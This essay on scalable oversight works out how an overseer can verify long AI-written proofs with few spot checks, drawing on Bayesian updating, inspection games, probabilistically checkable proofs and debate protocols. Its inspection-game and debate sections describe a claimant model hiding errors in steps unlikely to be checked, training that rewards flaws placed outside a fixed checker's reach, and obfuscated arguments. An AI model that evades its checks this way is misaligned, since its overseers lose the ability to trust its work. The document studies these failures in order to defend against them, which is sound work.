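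Links to things the claimant did not write deserve more weight. If step 30 reproduces a published formula that was not the target of the argument, the claimant had less opportunity to arrange the agreement than if step 30 agrees with step 12, since the same system wrote both steps. Even a published formula is weaker evidence when the model knew it and could have steered the derivation towards it. So the Viteri and DeDeo result probably applies only partly to AI proofs, and least of all to long proofs whose links are mostly between their own steps.

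### The proof and the theorem

An overseer who only wants to use the formula cares more about whether it is true than whether its proof is sound. Millican's discussion of Hume compares a bet with a message. A bet that pays only if ten horses all win is almost certain to lose. A message passed through ten unreliable people becomes worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make it false, and the listener is left with whatever they knew before. A failed proof is more like the message, since the formula may still be true.

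Let T mean that the theorem is true and S that the proof is sound. Then

P(T) = P(T | S) P(S) + P(T | not S) P(not S)

A sound proof guarantees its theorem, so P(T | S) is 1. Suppose the overseer gives the proof a 70% chance of being sound, and thinks the formula would have a 60% chance of being true if the proof were unsound. The probability that the formula is true is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%. If someone later finds a fatal error in the proof, the overseer's confidence in the formula should fall from 88% to 60%, not to zero.

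The 60% is harder to set. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay openly based on anecdotes, suggests that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, shows how easily flawed proofs are confused with false theorems. Lamport had said in talks over about ten years that a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems, and he later corrected this to incorrect proofs or theorems.

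People mostly try to prove things they already have reason to believe, which would explain the pattern. This explanation applies less to an AI system that works through thousands of open problems and will accept either a proof or a disproof. The formula gives 73% if P(T | not S) is 0.1, and 97% if it is 0.9.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem was flawed, although the theorem is true. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries match. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood found an error in one case. Kempe had freed up a color in that case by swapping colors along two chains of countries. Each swap works by itself, so a checker who examined them one at a time would have passed both, but doing both can leave two neighbors with the same color.

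After 1890, Kempe's proof no longer supported the four-color theorem, but the theorem was still true. In 1890, Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colors are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, also using Kempe's chains.

Wiles was eventually able to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He announced the proof in June 1993. While refereeing the manuscript, Nick Katz asked a series of questions that led Wiles to a gap in one critical part. The gap looked minor at first, but Wiles spent almost a year on it, later with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he saw in September 1994 that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would fill the gap. The published proof came to 129 pages and took months to verify,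 according to Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model has now written a complete proof in Lean, following a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor.

Early in 1994, nobody knew whether the gap in Wiles's proof could be repaired. An overseer in that position also has to estimate the probability of a repair. If the rest of the proof is certainly sound and the gap has a 50% chance of being repairable, the whole proof has a 50% chance of surviving, however large the sound part is.

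### A limit on extreme confidence

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same decomposition to estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the flawed case alone contributes one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

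The same reasoning limits how sure a proof can make anyone. If T means that the theorem is true and S means that its proof is sound, the probability that the theorem is false is at least P(not T | not S) × P(not S). If a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and the theorem would have a 40% chance of being false in that case, confidence in the theorem cannot exceed 99.96%. Some people claim much greater certainty than this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The calculation may be fair if the physics behind it is right, but nobody can be nearly that sure of the physics.

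One in a thousand may understate the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues also split the soundness of an argument about the physical world into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. In pure mathematics, the calculations are the main concern. But an AI system's argument that a chemical plant is safe could fail at any of the three, and even a perfect check of the arithmetic would not test the theory or the model. They judge one mistake per thousand simple calculations to be a reasonable guess, based on studies of dosing errors in hospitals. By the product rule,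 a report with 100 such calculations has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake.

A second argument can raise the limit. If another argument for the one-in-a-billion figure also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The overall risk then drops from about one in a million to about two in a billion. Two arguments from the same AI model are unlikely to be that independent, because whatever misled the model the first time could mislead it again.

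## Choosing which steps to check

Checking the five steps that looked most likely to fail raised the overseer's confidence in the 40-step proof from 50% to 75%, much more than checking five routine steps would have. Mathematicians are the obvious people to learn from about choosing steps, since they face this problem whenever they referee a long paper.

### How referees choose

A mathematics journal usually sends a paper to a single referee, with few instructions beyond a deadline. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, asked 27 journal editors what they expect of referees, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking proofs, six wanted the referee to check every proof in detail and five would accept checking only some, though one of the six admitted to being happy with a referee who checked only some. Estimates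 of the time a referee should spend on correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees check correctness well, but this is only the opinion of a small group.

How closely a referee reads often depends on who wrote the paper. One editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, but insisted on a full check of good results by a lesser-known author. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians six arguments and varied whether the supposed author was a mathematician or an undergraduate. The mathematicians' verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author.

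An AI system's good record is evidence that its argument is correct, and that evidence belongs in the overseer's prior. An overseer who also reads the argument less carefully because of that record has counted it twice.

Asking experts how they read may not help much either. In one survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, recorded the eye movements of ten mathematicians who each spent between 17 and 65 minutes reading a research paper in their own field. None of the ten skimmed, in the sense of reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. However, they were reading to write a summary, and mathematicians may count even an hour-long reading as a skim.

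An earlier experiment did ask people to look for errors. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, had 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judge six short proofs. The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, which suggests that they were working out why each line followed from the one before. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes but disagreed about the other three, and split six to six over one of them. One who doubted that proof worried about assumptions "hidden under the hood". So the place to look for errors in a proof may be the reasoning that the author left out between one line and the next.

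Unlike these readers, the referees for a proof of the Kepler conjecture had to choose a few steps from an argument too long to check. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced the proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it.

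The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the 99% came from the referees' checks of many separate claims in the proof. Every claim they checked was right, including some that took weeks to confirm. Those difficult claims were probably the best evidence, because a careless author could easily get a doubtful-looking claim wrong, while almost anyone gets the obvious ones right. Hales and colleagues later corrected errors in the original text, and in 2014 they finished a version that a computer could check.

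### Random and targeted checks

Suppose that the 40-step proof contains exactly one error, and that the overseer recognizes an error whenever they examine the step it is in. Eight steps look risky because they skip a calculation or cite an outside theorem. Together they have an 80% chance of containing the error, or 10% each, which leaves 0.625% for each of the other 32. (The earlier 75% figure assumed that the overseer could narrow the risk down further, with two thirds of it in just five steps.)

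Checking five of the 40 steps at random finds the faulty one 12.5% of the time, while checking five of the eight risky steps finds it 50% of the time. If the overseer can't tell which steps are risky, so that the error is equally likely to be anywhere, targeted checks still find it 12.5% of the time, the same as random checks. Targeting does worse than random checking only if the steps that look risky are safer than average, which could happen if an AI system writes its weakest steps in its most confident prose. If the eight steps had only a 10% chance of containing the error, checking five of them would find it 6.25% of the time.

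A second overseer helps only if the two choose different steps to check. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each extra expert who finds no error makes a proof more credible, because experts check in different ways according to their background and preferences. If two overseers each draw five steps at random, the chance that at least one of them examines the faulty step is 1 − (7/8)², or 23%. If both check the same five suspicious steps, the second adds no coverage. The best plan is to divide the work so that their ten checks cover all eight risky steps and two of the others, which finds the error 81% of the time.

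### When the claimant can predict the checks

These figures assume that the error was accidental. A claimant who knew that the overseer only examines the eight risky-looking steps could put the error in one of the other 32, where the targeted checks would miss it. Five random checks would still have a 12.5% chance of finding it, wherever it was.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. They began studying these games in the 1960s for arms control, where an inspector can make only a few visits and a country that wants to cheat will do so where it expects none. Any fixed schedule fails once the country learns it, so the inspector has to choose visits at random.

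In the 40-step version, the overseer assigns each step a probability of being checked. With five checks, these probabilities add up to 5, so their average is 12.5%. A claimant who knows the probabilities, but not which steps will be drawn, puts the error in the step least likely to be checked. That step's probability cannot be higher than the average, so no strategy guarantees more than a 12.5% chance of finding the error, and only equal probabilities guarantee that much.

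An overseer who is unsure about the claimant can use some of the five checks on steps picked at random from the eight risky ones, and the rest on steps picked at random from the other 32.

| Risky steps checked | Other steps checked | Chance of finding an accidental error | Chance of finding an error placed to avoid the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 3 | 2 | 31% | 6% |
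| 2 | 3 | 22% | 9% |
| 1 | 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Moving one check out of the risky group lowers the chance of catching an accidental error by about nine percentage points and raises the chance of catching a deliberate one by about three. On those numbers alone, the overseer should put all five checks on risky steps unless they think it at least 75% likely that the claimant is deliberately placing errors elsewhere. But if the overseer never checks the other 32 steps, a claimant can learn over many proofs that it is safe to hide errors there. It therefore seems sensible to keep at least one check random, even when the claimant appears honest.

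Random checks can also deter cheating, though checking five steps out of 40 does not deter much. If a claimant gains 1 from having a false proof accepted and loses c when caught, a 12.5% chance of being caught makes cheating a loss on average only if c is greater than 7.

An AI system could end up avoiding the checks without intending to. If developers train a model using a checker that always examines the same steps, flawed proofs will earn a reward only when their errors are in other steps, and training will favor such proofs.

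When the overseer chooses the steps matters as much as choosing them at random. If the overseer announces that step 17 will be checked while the claimant can still edit the proof, the claimant can fix step 17 and leave an error in step 23. The overseer should save a copy of the whole argument before drawing the step numbers, then judge the saved copy.

Saving a copy of the argument doesn't help when the overseer asks the AI model to justify a step further, because the model produces that justification after the overseer has chosen the step. The model could defend step 17 with one definition and later defend step 23 with a slightly different one. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, suggest a remedy that works only on software. Once the model has settled on an argument, the overseer saves the model's state, asks one question, restores the saved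 state and asks the next, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This protection fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

### Letting the claimant guide the check

Claimants often offer to show a busy overseer the key steps of a proof. An overseer who checks only those steps learns almost nothing about whether the proof is sound, because a claimant who knows of a bad step can leave it out. A faulty proof would then pass as easily as a sound one, so passing the check would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Honest claimants can mislead an overseer in the same way if they point to the steps they thought hardest about, since their mistakes are more likely to be in steps they gave no thought to.

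Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that when a person questions a language model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. Their example is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organizer checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. Asking the model for clarification may help the organizer decide where to look, but it doesn't count as evidence. The organizer can follow up on the model's answers as long as each round also includes a random check, with a probability fixed beforehand.

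The overseer can also check the claimant's summary of a step and learn little about the proof. Suppose the claimant summarizes step 23 by saying that a standard theorem lets us swap a limit and a sum. The overseer looks the theorem up, finds that it exists and moves on. But the summary leaves out a condition of the theorem that the sum in step 23 doesn't meet.

Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a judge questioned a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which language models' explanations made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept explanations that were convincing and wrong.

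The claimant also decides what counts as a step. Adding ten trivial steps to the proof would cut the chance that five random checks find the error from 12.5% to 10%. Packing three difficult inferences into one step would make that step harder to check properly. An overseer who suspects either tactic should redivide the argument before choosing steps at random.

### Two ways of finding the steps that matter

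A checker who draws steps at random from a numbered list can only draw steps the claimant wrote, so they will never draw a case the proof omits. Kempe's failed proof of the four-color theorem had this kind of gap, because he overlooked a way his two color swaps could interfere with each other.

*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, a 2026 paper, points out that one fatal error is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it means confirming that it establishes everything it has to. These obligations include the conditions of each theorem it uses, every case it has to cover, and the link between its last line and the claim. The paper's system, OC-PVerify, lists the riskiest obligations and checks them until one fails. If a step divides by some quantity, the list should include showing that the quantity isn't zero, even if the proof never mentions this. Before rejecting a proof, OC-PVerify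 confirms that the objection applies to what the proof actually says.

On 50 proofs from a benchmark of graded Olympiad solutions, the system raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four proofs. On a larger run of 300, an older method from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) was still the best, at 90%. It reads a proof in segments and rejects it if any reading flags an error. In a separate test, OC-PVerify accepted no faulty proofs and reached 96% accuracy, but it used the grading scheme, which nobody has for an open problem. So there is little evidence that listing obligations makes a better automatic grader. The list could still help a person with time for five checks, who can choose them from the list instead of from the claimant's steps, provided that someone other than the claimant wrote it.

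The second method is to ask for a step in much more detail and see whether anyone can supply it. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had an AI agent expand each step of a proof without changing the line of reasoning. The agent had to label everything it used as coming from the proof itself, outside literature or trivial background knowledge. For any result from the literature, it had to give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the result applied. If it couldn't complete a step, the proof did not pass.

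Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof's first batch, 10 of them flawed and 11 sound. The agent rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the sound ones. It wrongly rejected the other three because of conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, the agent would not assume that a certain kind of group is linear, which experts in the field take for granted.

The same model also got 18 of 21 right with a simpler procedure, reading the proof one sentence at a time, although it accepted one flawed proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when given a one-line request to find any flaws or gaps. Sun may be right to suspect that Gemini had seen discussions of these proofs in training, but the test doesn't show that detailed expansion works better than simply asking for errors.

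In the test, a single reading of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 flawed proofs. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking format. This suggests that steps that rely on an outside result are good candidates for expansion. The overseer should also make sure that the expansion defends the original step. A capable model may quietly replace a bad inference with a good one, which Sun's instructions forbid. The replacement could help repair the proof, but it shouldn't count as a pass for the original step.

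### Proofs written so that a few checks suffice

Checking five of 40 steps in an ordinary proof misses most errors. Computer scientists can write proofs for which a few random checks are enough, however long the proof. They call these probabilistically checkable proofs, and the main result about them, the PCP theorem, dates from 1992.

The theorem applies to proofs in a formal language, where exact rules determine whether each line follows. The claimant rewrites such a proof in a special, longer form. The verifier then reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen places in it. If the proof is valid and the claimant has encoded it correctly, the check always passes. If no valid proof of the claimed length exists, the check fails at least half the time, whatever the claimant wrote. The verifier can repeat the check with fresh random places, and the chance that a false claim survives k rounds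 is at most

(1/2)ᵏ

After 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million.

This works because the encoding spreads any error over most of the text. Suppose two lists of 40 numbers differ in a single entry. Comparing them at one random position finds the difference one time in 40. An encoding can treat each list as the values of a polynomial of degree at most 39 at the points 1 to 40, with arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, and write out the polynomial's values at all 1,009 points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 39 points, so the encoded lists differ in at least 970 places, and comparing them at one random position finds the difference at least 96% of the time.

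A real verifier has no correct list to compare with, and the claimant might send something that isn't a proper encoding of anything. In the full construction, the verifier therefore runs random tests to check whether the text is close to a proper encoding and whether the encoded proof obeys the rules. These tests also read only a few places in the text.

Ordinary prose lacks this property. If step 23 is wrong, the other 39 steps can read exactly as they would if it were right. Nobody can apply the encoding directly to prose either, because its tests depend on exact rules and a prose proof depends on the reader's judgment. An overseer who had a fully formal version would usually do better to have a computer check every line.

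Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that spot checks can work for arguments that rely on human judgment when the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the judgments were wrong. A claimant then has to get many judgments wrong to reach a false conclusion, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one. For example, if more than 5% must be wrong, 60 random checks will miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

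A verifier can check a tiny fraction of the steps and still be very unlikely to accept a false result. Guan and colleagues tested their rewinding method on robust computations that used up to 67 million judgments, with a small image classifier in place of the human judge. The verifier checked about 76 of those judgments, and the chance of accepting a false result was at most one in a trillion.

When a conclusion hinges on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all, and the 40-step proof is of this kind.

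### Debate

Another method is to let a critic that gains by finding an error choose which steps to check. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends a claim, a second attacks it, and a human judges. The two narrow their disagreement until it concerns something small enough for the judge to settle directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that one of the functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second picks out one line of the trace, which calls a library. They turn out to disagree about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding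 the rest of the program.

For a proof, the claimant could state what the first half establishes, and the critic could say which half contains the error. Repeating this on the chosen half narrows a 40-step proof to one step in at most six rounds, and a million-step proof in at most 20. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that if a debate can settle a problem, the judge needs to inspect only a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

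The judge saves this time by relying on the critic. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes the two AI systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that at least one of them tells the truth. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the proof, it may overlook the same error. The debate would then never reach the bad step, and the judge would have no reason to check it.

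### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when the critic is honest and knows the argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in debate experiments.

Suppose x is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime and divides the claim into a thousand parts, each ruling out factors in a certain range. The critic can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so it knows that at least one part is false. To identify a false part, it would have to find a factor of x, which no published method can do in a reasonable time for numbers this large. The critic will almost certainly challenge a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win. A judge could also run the fast test here, but many questions have no such shortcut.

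In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims. The critic, here called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the error. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one they reach. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to how far off the estimate was.

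In the example with x, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factors are will almost certainly pick a range without one. The estimate for that range is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gains almost nothing by obscuring the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward in this game against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim and its breakdown is stable. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low without using much more computation than the prover does. Training that reaches an equilibrium of the game should therefore produce a prover that answers nearly all questions correctly.

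The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't cover any particular proof. The estimator's work also grows eightfold for each additional subclaim per round. The theorem assumes that the human judges the last subclaim correctly. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

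The stability condition is the most restrictive assumption. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one subclaim. If a claim needs the support of a majority of published studies and two thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all 40 of its steps, ρ is 40. Splitting the proof into halves lowers ρ to 2 in each round, but it takes six rounds to reach a single step, and the product of ρ over those rounds is 2⁶, or 64.

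*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method that relies on the same condition. The critic either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the prover loses, or picks one subclaim at random to examine. If the prover falsely claims that two thirds of the studies agree, each random pick from those studies has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one that doesn't. If the prover claims that 50 out of 99 agree, a single study that doesn't would reverse the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

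With a low limit on ρ, both methods would reject the 40-step proof even if every step were correct. That may be reasonable for an argument of 40 vague judgments, but it rules out much of ordinary mathematics. Li and colleagues also prove that no debate can do substantially better if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions. For a proof that needs every step, the number of checks would have to grow in proportion to its length. An overseer with time for only five checks has to know more about the proof, such as where errors of this kind usually occur or whether another derivation gives the same formula.

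## Updating after a check passes or fails

The overseer reached 75% confidence only by knowing which steps looked risky. Without that knowledge, the overseer can only check five steps at random, and passing that check is much weaker evidence.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an argument has n steps, f of them fatally wrong, and the overseer checks b steps drawn at random without repeats. Write C(n, b) for the number of different sets of b steps that the overseer could draw. The argument passes only if all b come from the n − f correct steps, which leaves C(n − f, b) possible sets. If the overseer recognizes every wrong step they examine, the chance that the faulty argument passes is

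q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

If a 40-step proof has two errors and five of its steps are checked, it passes only when both errors are among the 35 unchecked steps. The probability is 35/40 for the first error and then 34/39 for the second, so the faulty proof passes 76% of the time.

The predictive value of a pass is the probability that the whole argument is free of error, given that the checked part showed none. With a prior p, Bayes' rule gives

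predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If an overseer starts out 50% confident that a 40-step proof is correct, checking five random steps and finding no errors raises that confidence only to 57%. The table shows how this figure changes with the number of errors the proof would contain if it were faulty.

| Errors in a faulty proof | Chance it passes five checks | Confidence after a pass | Clean checks needed for 90% |
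|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 53% | 36 |
| 2 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 5 | 49% | 67% | 14 |
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |

An overseer who doesn't know how many errors to expect can average over the possibilities. If half of faulty proofs have one error and half have five, a faulty proof passes 68% of the time, and a pass raises confidence that the proof is correct to 59%. Of the faulty proofs that pass, 64% have only one error, so most of them are the kind that further checks are least likely to catch.

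A pass is even weaker evidence if the overseer misses some errors. Suppose they notice 70% of the errors in the steps they examine (a sensitivity of 0.7). If the proof has two errors, the five checked steps include neither with probability 76.3%, one with probability 22.4% and both with probability 1.3%. The chance of a pass is then 0.763 + 0.224 × 0.3 + 0.013 × 0.3², or 83%, and confidence after a pass drops from 57% to about 55%. Even if this overseer read all 40 steps, they would miss both errors 9% of the time, and a pass would justify only 92% confidence.

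### Longer arguments, weaker passes

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this model to study AI-written summaries and reports that a reviewer has to approve after checking a few of their claims. They tested it with simulated audits of documents built from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, and unreliable ones also contained a fixed number of false or unsupported claims. For each setting, they built 1,000 documents of each kind and audited every document 20 times, using the labels as a perfect checker.

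Each document received five checks, and each unreliable document contained two bad claims. Adding true claims to lengthen the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 22% to 88%. With even prior odds that a document was reliable, the probability that a passing document was reliable fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, so a reviewer who watched only that rate would have thought quality was improving. A second collection, FEVER, gave almost the same results.

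Extra checks helped only a little. For 80-claim documents with five bad claims, going from three checks to ten raised the predictive value from 0.55 to 0.67. Length mattered far less when the number of bad claims grew with the document. When one claim in five was bad, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 as documents got longer. A few checks are therefore least informative about long documents that are almost entirely correct, the kind a strong AI system is likely to produce.

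Bańka and Chudziak also solve the formula for the number of checks a reviewer needs. With two bad claims and an even prior, a predictive value of 0.9 requires checking 7 of 10 claims, or 53 of 80. A value of 0.8 requires 5 of 10, or 40 of 80. To reach 0.9, q must be at most 1/9, so each of the two errors can have only about a one in three chance of going unchecked. The reviewer therefore has to check about two thirds of the document, however long it is. The paper also gives an approximation, b ≈ (n/f) × ln(1/q), which works only when the checks cover a small part of the document. For 80 claims and a target of 0.9, it gives 88 checks, which is more than the number of claims.

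The simulated audits were bound to match the formula closely because they drew labeled claims at random and used a checker that never made a mistake. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well real reviewers would do. The model assumes that every claim matters equally, that a single bad claim makes the document unreliable, that a reliable document always passes, and that all unreliable documents have the same known number of errors. Real errors tend to come in groups, which can make a random check more informative. If one misunderstanding spoils ten steps, checking any one of them can reveal it.

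### No errors, or only a few

A reader has to check most of a long argument to certify that it has no errors, but can estimate its error rate from a much smaller sample, because the sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on the argument's length.

When a random sample of m steps contains no errors, the usual estimate is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a complication, as long as m is above 30. The limit is the error rate p that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/m.

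Suppose an overseer checks 300 random steps of a 3,000-step argument and finds no errors. The rule puts the error rate below about 1%, which still allows up to about 30 wrong steps. If the argument had exactly one error, the checks would have missed it 90% of the time. An error rate below 1% might be good enough for a catalogue whose entries people look up one by one, but a proof that needs all 3,000 steps fails if one of them is fatally wrong.

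Aircraft software raises the same problem. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of an aircraft type, which may mean 100 million flights or more, while test flights may number only about 1,000. A thousand clean flights put the failure rate below 0.3%, which is nowhere near low enough. If p is the probability that the software has no faults at all, and r is its failure rate per flight if it does have faults, the chance of completing n flights without a failure is

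p + (1 − p)(1 − r)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. A 99% probability of no faults therefore supports a prediction over any number of flights. Rushby and colleagues think this confidence must come mainly from examining how engineers built the software, and that clean flights add some protection in case it has faults.

The rule of three doesn't account for what the overseer believed beforehand. If 17 of the 40 steps in a proof were wrong, five random checks would still find no errors 5.1% of the time. The checks therefore can't exclude 17 errors at the 95% level, even though few overseers would have thought that many plausible before checking.

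Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays, and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of serious reactions, though the old agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients. A doctor who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one could reasonably set the limit at 0.11%. Priors meant to be neutral don't solve the problem, because after only ten clean cases they give upper limits ranging from almost zero to 24%.

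Using the upper limit out of caution can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no known false positives. The rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate implied that she had less than a 2% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues used the average rate instead and put her chance at about 5%. Similarly, an overseer who assumes the worst about how often a checker raises false alarms will be too quick to dismiss its objections.

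Clean results are also weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. If none succeeds, the result favors a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

### When a check fails

A fatal error in one step is also evidence about the steps nobody has read, because it suggests that the claimant makes mistakes.

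Suppose a careful claimant gets 0.2% of steps wrong, a careless one gets 5% wrong, and the overseer is initially 80% sure that the claimant is careful. The overseer checks ten of the 40 steps. The probability that all ten are correct is 98% (0.998¹⁰) if the claimant is careful and 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the claimant is careless. Ten clean checks therefore multiply the odds that the claimant is careful by about 1.6, from 4:1 to 6.5:1. The probability of exactly one error in ten is 2.0% for a careful claimant and 31.5% for a careless one, so finding one error divides the odds by 16, from 4:1 to 1:4.

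| Result of ten checks | Chance the claimant is careful | Chance the other 30 steps are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 80% | 80% |
| No errors | 87% | 85% |
| One error | 20% | 36% |

After the one error, the overseer would need 57 clean checks in a row to be 80% confident again that the claimant is careful, but only 30 steps remain. If all 30 pass and someone repairs the bad step, the overseer can rely on the proof because they have checked all of it. They should still give the claimant only about a 52% chance of being careful, which matters when they decide how much to trust the claimant's next proof.

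A single failure can be evidence for a lower error rate. In Kaur's example, one harmful answer in 520 favors a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. The error in ten steps counts so heavily against the claimant because a careful claimant would rarely make it.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent tests once the overseer knows the kind of claimant. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that the same assumption can make software assessments "extremely optimistic". Ten steps that all repeat one routine calculation are closer to one test than to ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* adds that an assessor would see a long run of passes if the software had no faults, but also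 if the tests were so closely related that they all gave the same result.

Even after the claimant fixes an error, the error is still evidence that the claimant is less reliable. In the example, fixing the bad step raises the probability that the whole proof is correct from zero to 36%, assuming the fix is right, compared with 76% before the overseer checked anything. The overseer should also check the fix, because it is new work by the same claimant. If it takes ten new steps, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong.

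Confidence should recover fully only if the error turns out to be weak evidence about the rest of the argument. A misprint that careful and careless claimants are equally likely to make leaves the odds at 4:1. If the error has a clear cause, such as a wrong sign in a definition, the overseer can remove most of the reason for extra doubt by checking every step that uses the definition. If nobody can explain why the claimant made the mistake, the doubt should remain.

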